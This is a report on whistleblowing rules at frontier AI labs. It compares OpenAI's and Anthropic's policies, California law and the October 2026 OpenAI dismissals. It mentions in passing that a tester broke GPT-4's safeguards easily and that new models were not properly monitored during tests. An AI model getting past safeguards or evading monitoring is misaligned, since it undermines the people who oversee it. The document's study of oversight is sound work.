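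Before resigning, an employee at a private lab can check her equity agreement. It should specify whether she must sign a release to keep vested equity, who decides the release's terms, and whether the company can buy her out or exclude her from a sale. If she must sign a release, she can ask for a copy while she is still employed and has more than a week to read it.

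## Do company reporting policies make the limits clear?

In October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Employees who wonder whom they may tell about a safety concern will probably read a policy like this before a statute, since it is shorter and their employer wrote it for them. OpenAI replaced the policy with a much longer one in January 2026. The new version is clear about disclosures to government agencies but much less clear about disclosures to anyone else outside the company.

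### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) included AI safety among its examples of reportable concerns, but only where someone had violated a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated objections to product launches as disagreements about business decisions and referred them to the team in charge. If the researcher in the cyberattack example had complained that the new safeguards were too weak, her complaint could have gone to the people who had approved them.

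OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides concerns into Misconduct and AI Safety Concerns. An employee can raise an AI Safety Concern even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include gaps in safety testing, insufficient safeguards and new risks from a model's capabilities.

| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy: Misconduct | 2026 policy: AI Safety Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy | Breaches of law or company policy, and workplace dangers | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
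| Who receives reports | Managers, HR, Legal or the anonymous Integrity Line | The same, plus Compliance and security investigators | Colleagues and managers during normal work, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Timelines | None | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days | None |
| What happens next | An investigation | An investigation | A review that OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation |

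When an employee raises an AI Safety Concern, OpenAI promises only to tell them when the review has ended. Compliance staff and technical experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new timelines without mentioning that they apply only to Misconduct.

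The category of a concern therefore matters, but the two categories overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, as an AI Safety Concern. But it treats intentional violations of its safety policies, and any violation of law, as Misconduct. An engineer who finds that a team skipped a required test may not know whether the team did so on purpose. Even an accidental breach may now be unlawful, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The engineer has good reason to report it as possible Misconduct and mention SB 53, since that should lead to an investigation with deadlines.

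The 2024 policy also forbade staff to try to identify anyone who had used the Integrity Line anonymously. The main text of the new policy omits that rule, although OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify the person. Even without metadata, a report describing test results that only four people have seen could narrow the search to those four.

### Which outsiders may an OpenAI employee tell?

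OpenAI tells staff that "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority". They do not have to notify the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith. The authorities include the SEC, Congress, the California Attorney General and any other government body that enforces laws or may legally receive reports. In 2024 OpenAI had said only that it did not prohibit reports to law enforcement agencies.

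OpenAI's new promise is broader than California law because it covers contractors as well as employees and has no casualty threshold. The promise would therefore cover the product engineer who fears 40 deaths if she told the Attorney General, although SB 53 probably does not protect her.

Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as Misconduct. An employee can tell from these two passages that she may go to the Attorney General but may not leak confidential documents to a newspaper. The policy is less clear about whether she may talk to an outside evaluator, an academic or a civil society group. The promise does not cover these third parties because they are not authorities, but whether a disclosure to them is "unauthorized" depends on who can authorise it, which the policy does not explain.

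This is especially confusing for staff who work with evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, that it had given several outside organisations early access to GPT-5.5. It also described a longer-term project with METR, an evaluation group, on the risk of losing control of AI. An engineer who may discuss one model with METR could easily assume that she may mention a problem with another. The safest reading is that she needs permission for each disclosure of confidential information. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 suggests that it takes a strict view.

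It is also unclear whether some government bodies count as outside authorities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation probably does, because it can receive reports under SB 53. Britain's AI Security Institute enforces no laws, and an employee would have to find out whether it is legally authorised to receive her report.

Employees may know whom they can tell about a concern but not what evidence they can take. OpenAI's policy treats removing documents from its systems as theft "unless protected by law", while a separate entry on security forbids "exfiltration of internal information" without stating any exception. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that staff may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. This wording is legally careful, but it helps only readers who already know which disclosures the law protects.

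OpenAI is more explicit with its European staff. An appendix for the EU explains when the law may protect disclosures to the media or civil society groups, and warns that it may not protect other disclosures. American staff get no such explanation. OpenAI could tell them in one sentence that evaluators, academics, campaign groups and journalists are not outside authorities, and that staff need permission before giving any of these people or groups confidential information.

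OpenAI has also described its policy in a way that could mislead people. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies whether they protect disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists and civil society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer "Full", meaning broad protection, but its note mentioned only government agencies. Someone who saw the answer without the note could think the policy protected a conversation with a journalist.

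### Anthropic's partial policy

Anthropic published a reporting policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that other misconduct, including other breaches of law, falls under policies Anthropic has not published. Staff can report anonymously through a tool from NAVEX, an outside company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

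Anthropic told FLI that it had updated the policy in February 2026. The update added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation, which should help people who are unsure whether they have anything to report. FLI scored a version dated March 24, 2026.

The policy's narrow scope is a bigger problem now that Anthropic has two safety frameworks, the RSP, which remains voluntary, and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other laws. A breach of the compliance framework is a breach of law, so section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports one to a manager or an agency. But Anthropic has not published the policy that governs such reports. An employee who reports a breach of the RSP alone can use the published policy but may not be protected by any statute.

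If the cyberattack researcher worked at Anthropic, she might not be able to use the published policy. The company lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks its compliance framework covers, but not among the subjects of the RSP's current thresholds. She would probably have to rely on Anthropic's unpublished whistleblowing policy. The company told FLI that this policy covers violations of law, company policies and company standards.

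Employees also have to check which version of the RSP applies. FLI's reviewers criticised version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, for retreating from an earlier commitment to pause development. A decision that breached the RSP in January might therefore have complied in March. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

When the reporting policy first appeared, Anthropic described internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law it meant. SB 53 would protect some of these reports, but probably not a salesperson's report that the company had broken a purely voluntary commitment. AIWI also wanted to know how far the policy covers research partners and evaluators, who seem to be able to use the channel to report concerns to Anthropic. Even if they can, that does not give Anthropic's staff permission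 to take concerns to an evaluator.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a full whistleblowing policy by June 3, 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence for its latest index. Current staff can presumably look up the internal policies, but job applicants, former employees and outside lawyers usually cannot.

Google DeepMind relies on Google's public Code of Conduct, which lists places to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. In late 2025 Google told the Future of Life Institute that it also had several internal whistleblowing policies. Meta's code likewise refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders cannot read.

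In its answers for the 2026 index, Meta said it was developing a new procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, and every report will eventually go to the Chief AI Officer, among others. That could deter employees from complaining about the Chief AI Officer's decisions. SB 53 has required large developers to offer an anonymous channel for such concerns since January 2026, though Meta's existing integrity line may already meet that requirement.

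Less is known about xAI, which did not answer FLI's 2026 survey. It has said publicly that employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. In late 2025 it told FLI that its unpublished policy covered violations of laws and regulations, but it did not select the option for safety concerns about conduct that breaks no rule. The policy protected external reports only if they went to a competent regulator. An xAI engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous release might have found nothing in the policy that applied to her.

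AIWI's *AI Companies*, a public call for labs to publish their policies, argues that labs lose nothing by doing so, because these documents contain procedures rather than trade secrets. That seems right, and companies in other industries, including Heineken and Tata Steel, already publish theirs. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, but he would not name the company. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered Transformer's questions about publishing a policy.

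### What AIWI and the Future of Life Institute found

AIWI made 13 recommendations after reviewing OpenAI's 2024 policy. It judged that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the new version the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may have had little influence.

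AIWI still found important gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent the Compliance team is from executives, or how an employee can appeal the outcome. The policy also lacks several commitments that would match SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates during an investigation, quarterly reports to directors and an annual notice of employees' rights. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy.

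An OpenAI employee's access to the company's anonymous reporting channel, the Integrity Line, is not evidence that she is a covered employee under SB 53. AIWI may be too generous when it suggests that OpenAI may regard all its employees as covered because it does not restrict who can use the channel. A company can open a channel to everyone without accepting that the statute protects everyone who uses it.

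FLI scored each company's whistleblowing policy out of 10, using 29 criteria. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The gap between xAI and the others is probably meaningful, but the order of the top three is not. FLI gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy says the company can communicate with anonymous reporters through the Integrity Line. Full marks on that criterion would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6.

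The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also gives companies credit for their survey answers, which can favour those that publish less. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the full ten marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, although Anthropic had not published a policy at the time. In 2026, when Anthropic's policy was public, FLI cut the company's score on this criterion to zero. OpenAI's score fell to five, but Google kept its ten and still had not published a full policy. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

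AIWI and FLI both campaign on AI risk, and AIWI wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, so they have reason to emphasise shortcomings. But anyone can check their claims about a published policy against the text, as with the Integrity Line. A more serious limitation is that the scores are based on what companies have written or said in survey responses, not on how they treat people who report. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 between the two editions of the index, while it was still enforcing its non-disparagement agreement with Sarah Wynn-Williams. None of the five companies scored above zero for measuring how well its reporting system works.

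### Can an employee enforce a policy promise?

Most American lab employees probably work at will, so their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. If a statute protects a report, the employee can sue under it and has less need of the company's policy. The policy matters most where the company has promised more than the law requires, as OpenAI has to the product engineer. If OpenAI fired her for calling the Attorney General, she would probably have to argue that the promise was binding.

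California courts sometimes treat a company's policies as part of the employment contract. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), the state's Supreme Court held that an employer's policies and conduct could create an implied promise not to fire an employee without good cause. But in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the court noted that most courts had refused to let an implied promise override an at-will agreement the employee had signed. AIWI describes at-will terms as standard at American technology companies.

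The engineer could answer that she relied on OpenAI's express promise not to punish her for one specific act, not on an implied promise of a secure job. This is a reasonable argument, but she could not know beforehand whether it would succeed. If her contract requires arbitration, she might have to make the argument in private, where a win would do little to settle the question for her colleagues.

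A company can also withdraw its promise. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed an employer to end a job security policy that had no fixed duration, if the policy had been in force for a reasonable time and the employer gave reasonable notice. An employee should therefore save a copy of the policy that applied when she made her report, if her company allows it.

AIWI wants companies to state that their policies create rights individuals can enforce. OpenAI's policy includes neither that statement nor a warning that its promise not to retaliate may be voluntary. OpenAI could remove most of the doubt by adding that the promise is a binding exception to at-will employment. Without that addition, employees may reasonably suspect that the company wants to avoid being bound.

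Even an unenforceable promise can help an employee who sues under a statute. If the company ignored its own procedure before firing her, she can argue that its official reason was a pretext. But she may have trouble getting the records. AIWI notes that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of reports and investigations.

### Whom can an unsure employee ask?

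OpenAI directs questions about its policy to the Compliance team, which should know how the company interprets its rules and may be able to find out who can authorise a conversation with an evaluator. Written permission from the team would give an employee some evidence that her disclosure was not "unauthorized". But the team works for the company, and asking it may reveal that she is considering a report. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had taken training on internal whistleblowing. The employee could ask anonymously, although a detailed question might still identify her.

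AIWI cites research that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. This figure may overstate the danger of internal reporting. If most whistleblowers report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too, even if internal reporting adds no risk. Around three quarters of people who received SEC awards had first reported inside their organisations. The 90% figure is still a good reason to get advice before sending a serious complaint to the company.

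Company lawyers are a poor choice for advice about an employee's own rights, because their client is the company. If an employee tells them about a dangerous model, the company normally controls any legal privilege over the conversation and can disclose what she said. The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit quoted by AIWI, warns that these lawyers have no obligation to pass her complaint to the government. OpenAI's 2024 policy sent employees with questions to the legal team, so sending them to Compliance instead is an improvement if Compliance is reasonably independent.

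A lawyer the employee hires herself owes duties to her and must generally keep her information confidential. AIWI recommends talking to one before escalating a high-stakes concern. This is good advice because a lawyer can help her much more before an unprotected disclosure than after one. If the danger she is worried about may be legal, the federal trade secret immunity might not cover what she shows the lawyer, so she should start with a general description and ask what she can safely share.

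Independent advice can be expensive, and few lawyers know both employment law and frontier AI. AIWI's Contact Hub can put insiders in touch with nonprofits and lawyers who work for free. Even a good lawyer may only be able to tell an employee that the law is unclear, but that is worth knowing before she risks her job.

She may be unsure about a technical question rather than a legal one, such as whether a test result shows that a model is dangerous. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom the insider and AIWI choose together. An expert's agreement could help her show that she had reasonable cause for concern. But the expert is not her lawyer, so legal privilege probably would not cover the conversation, and American whistleblower statutes generally would not protect it either. AIWI intends the service for questions that reveal no confidential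 information, but it may be hard to ask whether a result is alarming without describing it. An OpenAI employee who gives too much detail could make an unauthorised disclosure, which her company's policy forbids.

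## What have dismissals and resignations taught employees about the limits?

Employees who can't tell from a policy what they may disclose can look at what happened to colleagues who came near the limits. In October 2026, OpenAI's staff had three such colleagues.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" but did not specify what they had done (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

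The researchers replied on October 8 by publishing a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Their individual accounts differ a good deal.

Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies "in real time", and Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

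Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep frontier models monitorable, which includes being able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his account of the exit call, in which OpenAI told him that he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he had discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

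Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and her account has little to do with outside groups. She said she had access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

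OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day in a statement that cited "a thorough investigation" and violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's denial that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is true, the researchers' accounts are incomplete, but OpenAI has not published evidence for it. Balesni has publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns to the three in writing.

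More details emerged later in the month. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. The arrest might help explain why the company was so strict.

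The Signal setting proves little by itself. Many people use it for ordinary privacy, though an investigator could reasonably find it suspicious in chats with an outside expert. It may also have deleted messages that would have cleared the researchers.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and requested answers by November 13.

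### What rule could the researchers have consulted?

All three researchers were very probably covered employees under SB 53. That status would not have protected a disclosure to METR or Redwood Research, because California's whistleblower statutes name neither as a recipient.

But the researchers say that OpenAI had authorised what they did, not that they were blowing the whistle, so the rule they needed was the company's own. Its policy forbids unauthorised disclosure to third parties but doesn't explain who can authorise it. OpenAI had clearly authorised Korbak to talk to METR, but it was unclear which information he could share and through which channels. Nolan reports that OpenAI also gave Redwood, along with METR, six days of access after the breach, so it may have allowed employees to discuss the breach with someone at Redwood but not the design of an unreleased model.

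OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe rules that were still being developed. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information without approval but no settled procedure for approving what an investigator tells an auditor in a specific case.

Balesni seems to have relied on what the letter describes as an "understanding" that senior people favoured his work. That is weaker than permission to send a particular document to a particular person. An employee in his position would be safer with written approval that names the recipient and the subject. Getting that approval would slow the work down, though, and the researchers argue that the work is useful because of close and frequent contact with outside experts.

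A report to a regulator would have been much safer under both California law and OpenAI's policy. California's Attorney General was looking for information and, in the same week as the dismissals, issued OpenAI an investigative subpoena over cybersecurity incidents.

Protection would still have depended on what the employee reported. Evidence that OpenAI had made false statements about a catastrophic risk would probably have qualified, but evidence that a new model was harder to monitor might not have, because that alone does not show a catastrophic risk. A protected report also would not have excused separate misconduct, such as deliberately reading an executive's email.

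Reporting to a regulator such as the Attorney General also wouldn't have achieved what Korbak and Balesni describe. Korbak was helping an auditor work out what had gone wrong, and Balesni was trying to get rival companies to agree on something.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, is far more critical of OpenAI in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. They point out that Altman called "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea" less than three weeks before the dismissals. Koch runs AIWI, and the commentary argues for a cause its writers work on. The alleged contradiction is also unproven, since a company can welcome auditors and still decide what they see. But as auditors gain more access, more employees will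 have to talk to them, and those employees will need to know what they may say.

The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess". A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations. Clarifying these rules would help remaining staff more than any further argument about who was right.

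### Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future superintelligent systems, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. In June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety and security after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo calling the company's security inadequate, and he said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI later said the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

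*OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that OpenAI also objected to Aschenbrenner's outside conversations about policy, including a message to a friend. Aschenbrenner said that such conversations were normal at the company, but he still lost his job. Two years later, Balesni also lost his job after doing what he thought was normal.

California law would not have reassured him. It did not protect disclosures to the outside researchers. It might have protected the memo to the board, but weak security at an AI company was not obviously illegal in 2024.

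The second case involved a concern raised inside the company. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team, in early January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the company could keep teenagers out. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

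Even if OpenAI did dismiss her because she opposed the product, she might have had no claim under California's whistleblower statutes. It is not clear that the launch would have broken any law, and the harm she feared was far from a catastrophic risk. An employee who raises a concern only with colleagues can therefore avoid any dispute about leaks and still be unprotected.

### Why outsiders can rarely identify retaliation

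An employee who broke a rule can still be a victim of retaliation, because a company can have two reasons for dismissing someone. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), a paint company had dismissed a sales manager, citing poor performance. He said it had really dismissed him for reporting his supervisor, who had ordered him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back. The California Supreme Court applied the rules of proof that SB 53 now also uses, under which his report only had to have contributed to the decision.

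A court deciding which reason for a dismissal mattered would want to know when the investigation began, what managers wrote to each other, and how the company treated other people who broke the same rule. Outsiders almost never see this evidence, and probably won't if the case settles or goes to private arbitration.

The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation, especially for safety staff. California presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, although the employer can rebut the presumption. That makes sense for someone who rarely complains, but a safety researcher may raise concerns every week, so almost any dismissal would closely follow one.

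Finding a real violation doesn't prove that it was the reason for a dismissal either. According to Mowshowitz, the team that accused Aschenbrenner of leaking had gone through all his communications. A search that thorough would probably find that many employees had broken a broad confidentiality rule at some point. Knowing why the company searched his messages and not someone else's would reveal more. Mowshowitz concludes that the allegation was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, which is a lot to assume.

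A company's silence is similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI may be withholding details because its case is weak, but it may also want to protect an employee's privacy, avoid a defamation claim, or keep secret the information it accuses the researchers of sharing. The dismissed employees have their own reasons to leave things out, and may not know why they lost their jobs.

The public evidence neither establishes nor rules out retaliation in any of these cases. Current employees may know more, but perhaps not much more. Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three.

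### Those who resigned and criticised their companies

Other employees left voluntarily that autumn and criticised their companies in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to his decision, and that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention.

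David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Neither man is reported to have released internal documents or unpublished test results. Robinson presumably knows what his team left out of the safety reports, which is the sort of information a confidentiality agreement would cover. Both men could make serious accusations without disclosing secrets because they gave their own judgement of how their companies behaved.

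No legal action against either man is publicly known. It probably helped that their companies backed away from non-disparagement clauses in 2024. Sofia Liguori took a bigger legal risk when she left Google DeepMind that October, because her lifetime non-disparagement agreement was still in place.

### What could a colleague reasonably conclude?

An OpenAI employee could reasonably conclude that talking to an outside safety group without specific permission is risky, even if her job involves talking to that group. She could also conclude that former employees who have checked what they signed can usually criticise a lab harshly if they stick to opinions and public facts.

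Comparing the dismissals with the cases of Coxon and Robinson requires care. OpenAI accused current employees of mishandling secrets, while Coxon and Robinson were former employees who expressed opinions. Resigning would not have freed anyone to share a model's design. The dismissals also do not show that OpenAI would fire a current employee for saying publicly what Robinson said.

There is some evidence that OpenAI might not punish all dissent, despite the three dismissals. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Wang, who had coined the word "pacing", later lost her job, but there are no reports that OpenAI dismissed signatories in large numbers. This evidence is limited, because signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than speaking alone, and the letter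 did not require anyone to reveal a secret.

Wang warned her former colleagues that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups, "you could be next". The research leader told them the opposite in the memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Employees who believe Wang may keep quiet even with their managers or the Attorney General, although the law is much more likely to protect them there.

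Publicised cases are also a biased sample. A dismissal makes news when the employee is prominent or willing to talk, and when the company is already under scrutiny. When an employee reports a problem and her manager fixes it, there is usually no news story. Public critics are unusual because others who feared a lawsuit, or received a threatening letter from a company's lawyers, may have said nothing.

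According to Constantin's account of the House Democrats' letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. The public would probably never have heard about the warning without the breach.

None of these cases was mainly about a report to a regulator, the route the law protects best. Such reports are usually confidential, so employees rarely learn the outcome. SB 53 should improve this a little, because from January 2027 it requires the California Attorney General to publish anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports each year.

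## How much do employees know about their rights?

Nobody has published a test of how well frontier lab employees understand whistleblower law. AIWI has asked some of them about their companies' reporting channels, and others have asked AI workers more generally why they keep quiet. The best tests of legal knowledge were given to workers outside AI, many of whom were wrong about their rights.

### What AIWI learned from lab insiders

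In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said his group had talked to 170 AI governance researchers and "some insiders". AIWI describes the insiders as current and former employees and contractors, but does not state how many it talked to or how it chose them. Many of these insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. AIWI's research suggests they suspect that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel is a trap that would make their working lives harder.

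AIWI then ran an anonymous survey. It made a separate link for each company and spread the links through its own network, then opened the survey to any lab insider who wanted to answer. Responses were still coming in when Koch gave these early results:

- 55% worked for companies that claim to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- More than 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
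- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch added that the vast majority had received no training on internal channels.

The 55% figure combines people who had never heard of their company's policy with people who had heard of it but could not find it. The second problem is much easier to fix, since someone who knows a policy exists can ask for it or search for it. The figure also measures awareness of a company document, not of the law. An engineer could know that California protects reports to the Attorney General without knowing that her employer runs a hotline.

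Two other answers bear more directly on what respondents knew about the law. Some did not know whether they were allowed to take a concern to the board. Some thought that if they found something important, their only option was to go straight to a journalist. For an American employee who wants legal protection, that is one of the worst choices. But these respondents may have thought so because they expected nobody else to act, not because they misunderstood the law.

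An employee who doubts how serious a risk is can also be unsure whether the law protects her, because SB 53 protects a report of danger only if she has reasonable cause to believe the risk is catastrophic. Koch recalled a senior safety employee who rated this doubt as an extremely high barrier to speaking up, while junior staff often rated it lower. He wondered whether junior staff work on more concrete problems, but warned that the difference might come from a small sample. The junior staff may also have been overconfident.

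According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, insiders kept asking how they could get an expert's view of a concern without revealing confidential information. People who ask this know they have a duty of confidence, but can't tell how much they may say before they breach it.

The respondents' doubts about government agencies could explain some of the ignorance about legal rights. An engineer who thinks the Attorney General's staff would not understand her evidence has little reason to find out whether the law would protect her for sending it. One respondent would not try to contact the government without knowing the right person or agency, and at the time there was no obvious one. Since then, SB 53 has named the Attorney General as a recipient and the EU's AI Office has opened its whistleblower tool, so the same person might answer differently now.

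These are probably the best figures available on lab insiders, but they are hard to check. Koch rephrased the comments he quoted, so their exact wording means little. Recruiting through a whistleblower charity's network could bias the results in either direction. People in that network probably know more about reporting than their colleagues, but those who have struggled to find a channel may be keener to answer. The findings also suited AIWI's purposes. On July 30, three weeks before the episode, it had launched a campaign for companies to publish their policies (AIWI, 2025), and Koch argued that publication would help insiders understand their protections.

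The figures are also dated. AIWI collected them before California enacted SB 53, before Anthropic published its partial policy and before OpenAI replaced its short policy with a long one.

### Two people who did not know the rules

Koch described a former Google researcher who had complained internally about research misconduct. Google dismissed the researcher, tried to have the resulting case thrown out, and eventually settled. Koch recalled that the researcher had used the word "fraud" in some emails, which later helped show a reasonable belief that someone had broken the law. A friend also happened to know a lawyer with some whistleblowing experience. The researcher attributed all this to luck.

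Section 1102.5 requires a reasonable belief in a violation. No whistleblower statute requires the word "fraud", but an email that mentions fraud is better evidence of that belief than one that calls the research sloppy. An employee who knew this could name the suspected violation in her first message.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who donates to AIWI, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, before its release, and found the safeguards trivially easy to break. OpenAI had not asked him to sign an NDA when he joined the testing programme, and it was debatable whether one bound him. He asked friends in AI safety for advice, and one suggested going to OpenAI's board, which had not occurred to him. After he spoke to a board member, OpenAI removed him from the programme, saying he had talked to outsiders.

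Labenz knew that OpenAI would not want him to talk, but he did not know whether he legally could. As an outside tester, he probably had no protection under California's general whistleblower statute. He was still safer than most lab employees because his income did not depend on OpenAI.

Koch has also noticed that people who go over a manager's head often don't think of themselves as whistleblowers yet, because they think they are doing their jobs. This makes them less likely to look up whistleblower law before they act. It is also a problem for surveys, because someone who only wants a second opinion on a failed test may think that questions about whistleblowing don't apply to her.

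### The survey with Coventry University

AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the structure and questions. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta is invited to take part. The survey covers the concerns staff could raise, how they evaluate those concerns, what stops them from speaking up, and which disclosure channels exist.

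Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI cannot simply ask respondents to prove where they work. It relies on four checks instead:

- It recruits in ways that give a first indication of whether respondents really work at a lab.
- It looks for odd patterns in how they move through the survey.
- It asks trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer.
- It removes contradictory answers that suggest bad faith.

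These checks should catch pranksters and automated responses, but are less likely to catch a former employee, who could answer the trivial questions from memory.

AIWI's privacy promises are slightly inconsistent. It tells respondents that it collects no metadata, but also that it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect false answers. It probably means that it records how people fill in the survey but not where they are or which device they use. But a nervous employee might abandon the survey after reading this, and if the most fearful employees drop out, the results will make the labs look safer than they are.

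Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. This protects respondents sensibly but limits what AIWI can learn. If someone says she knows of no policy and doesn't name her employer, the researchers can't tell whether she missed the policy or the company has none.

AIWI has promised to publish a report. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### How one Anthropic employee found the channel

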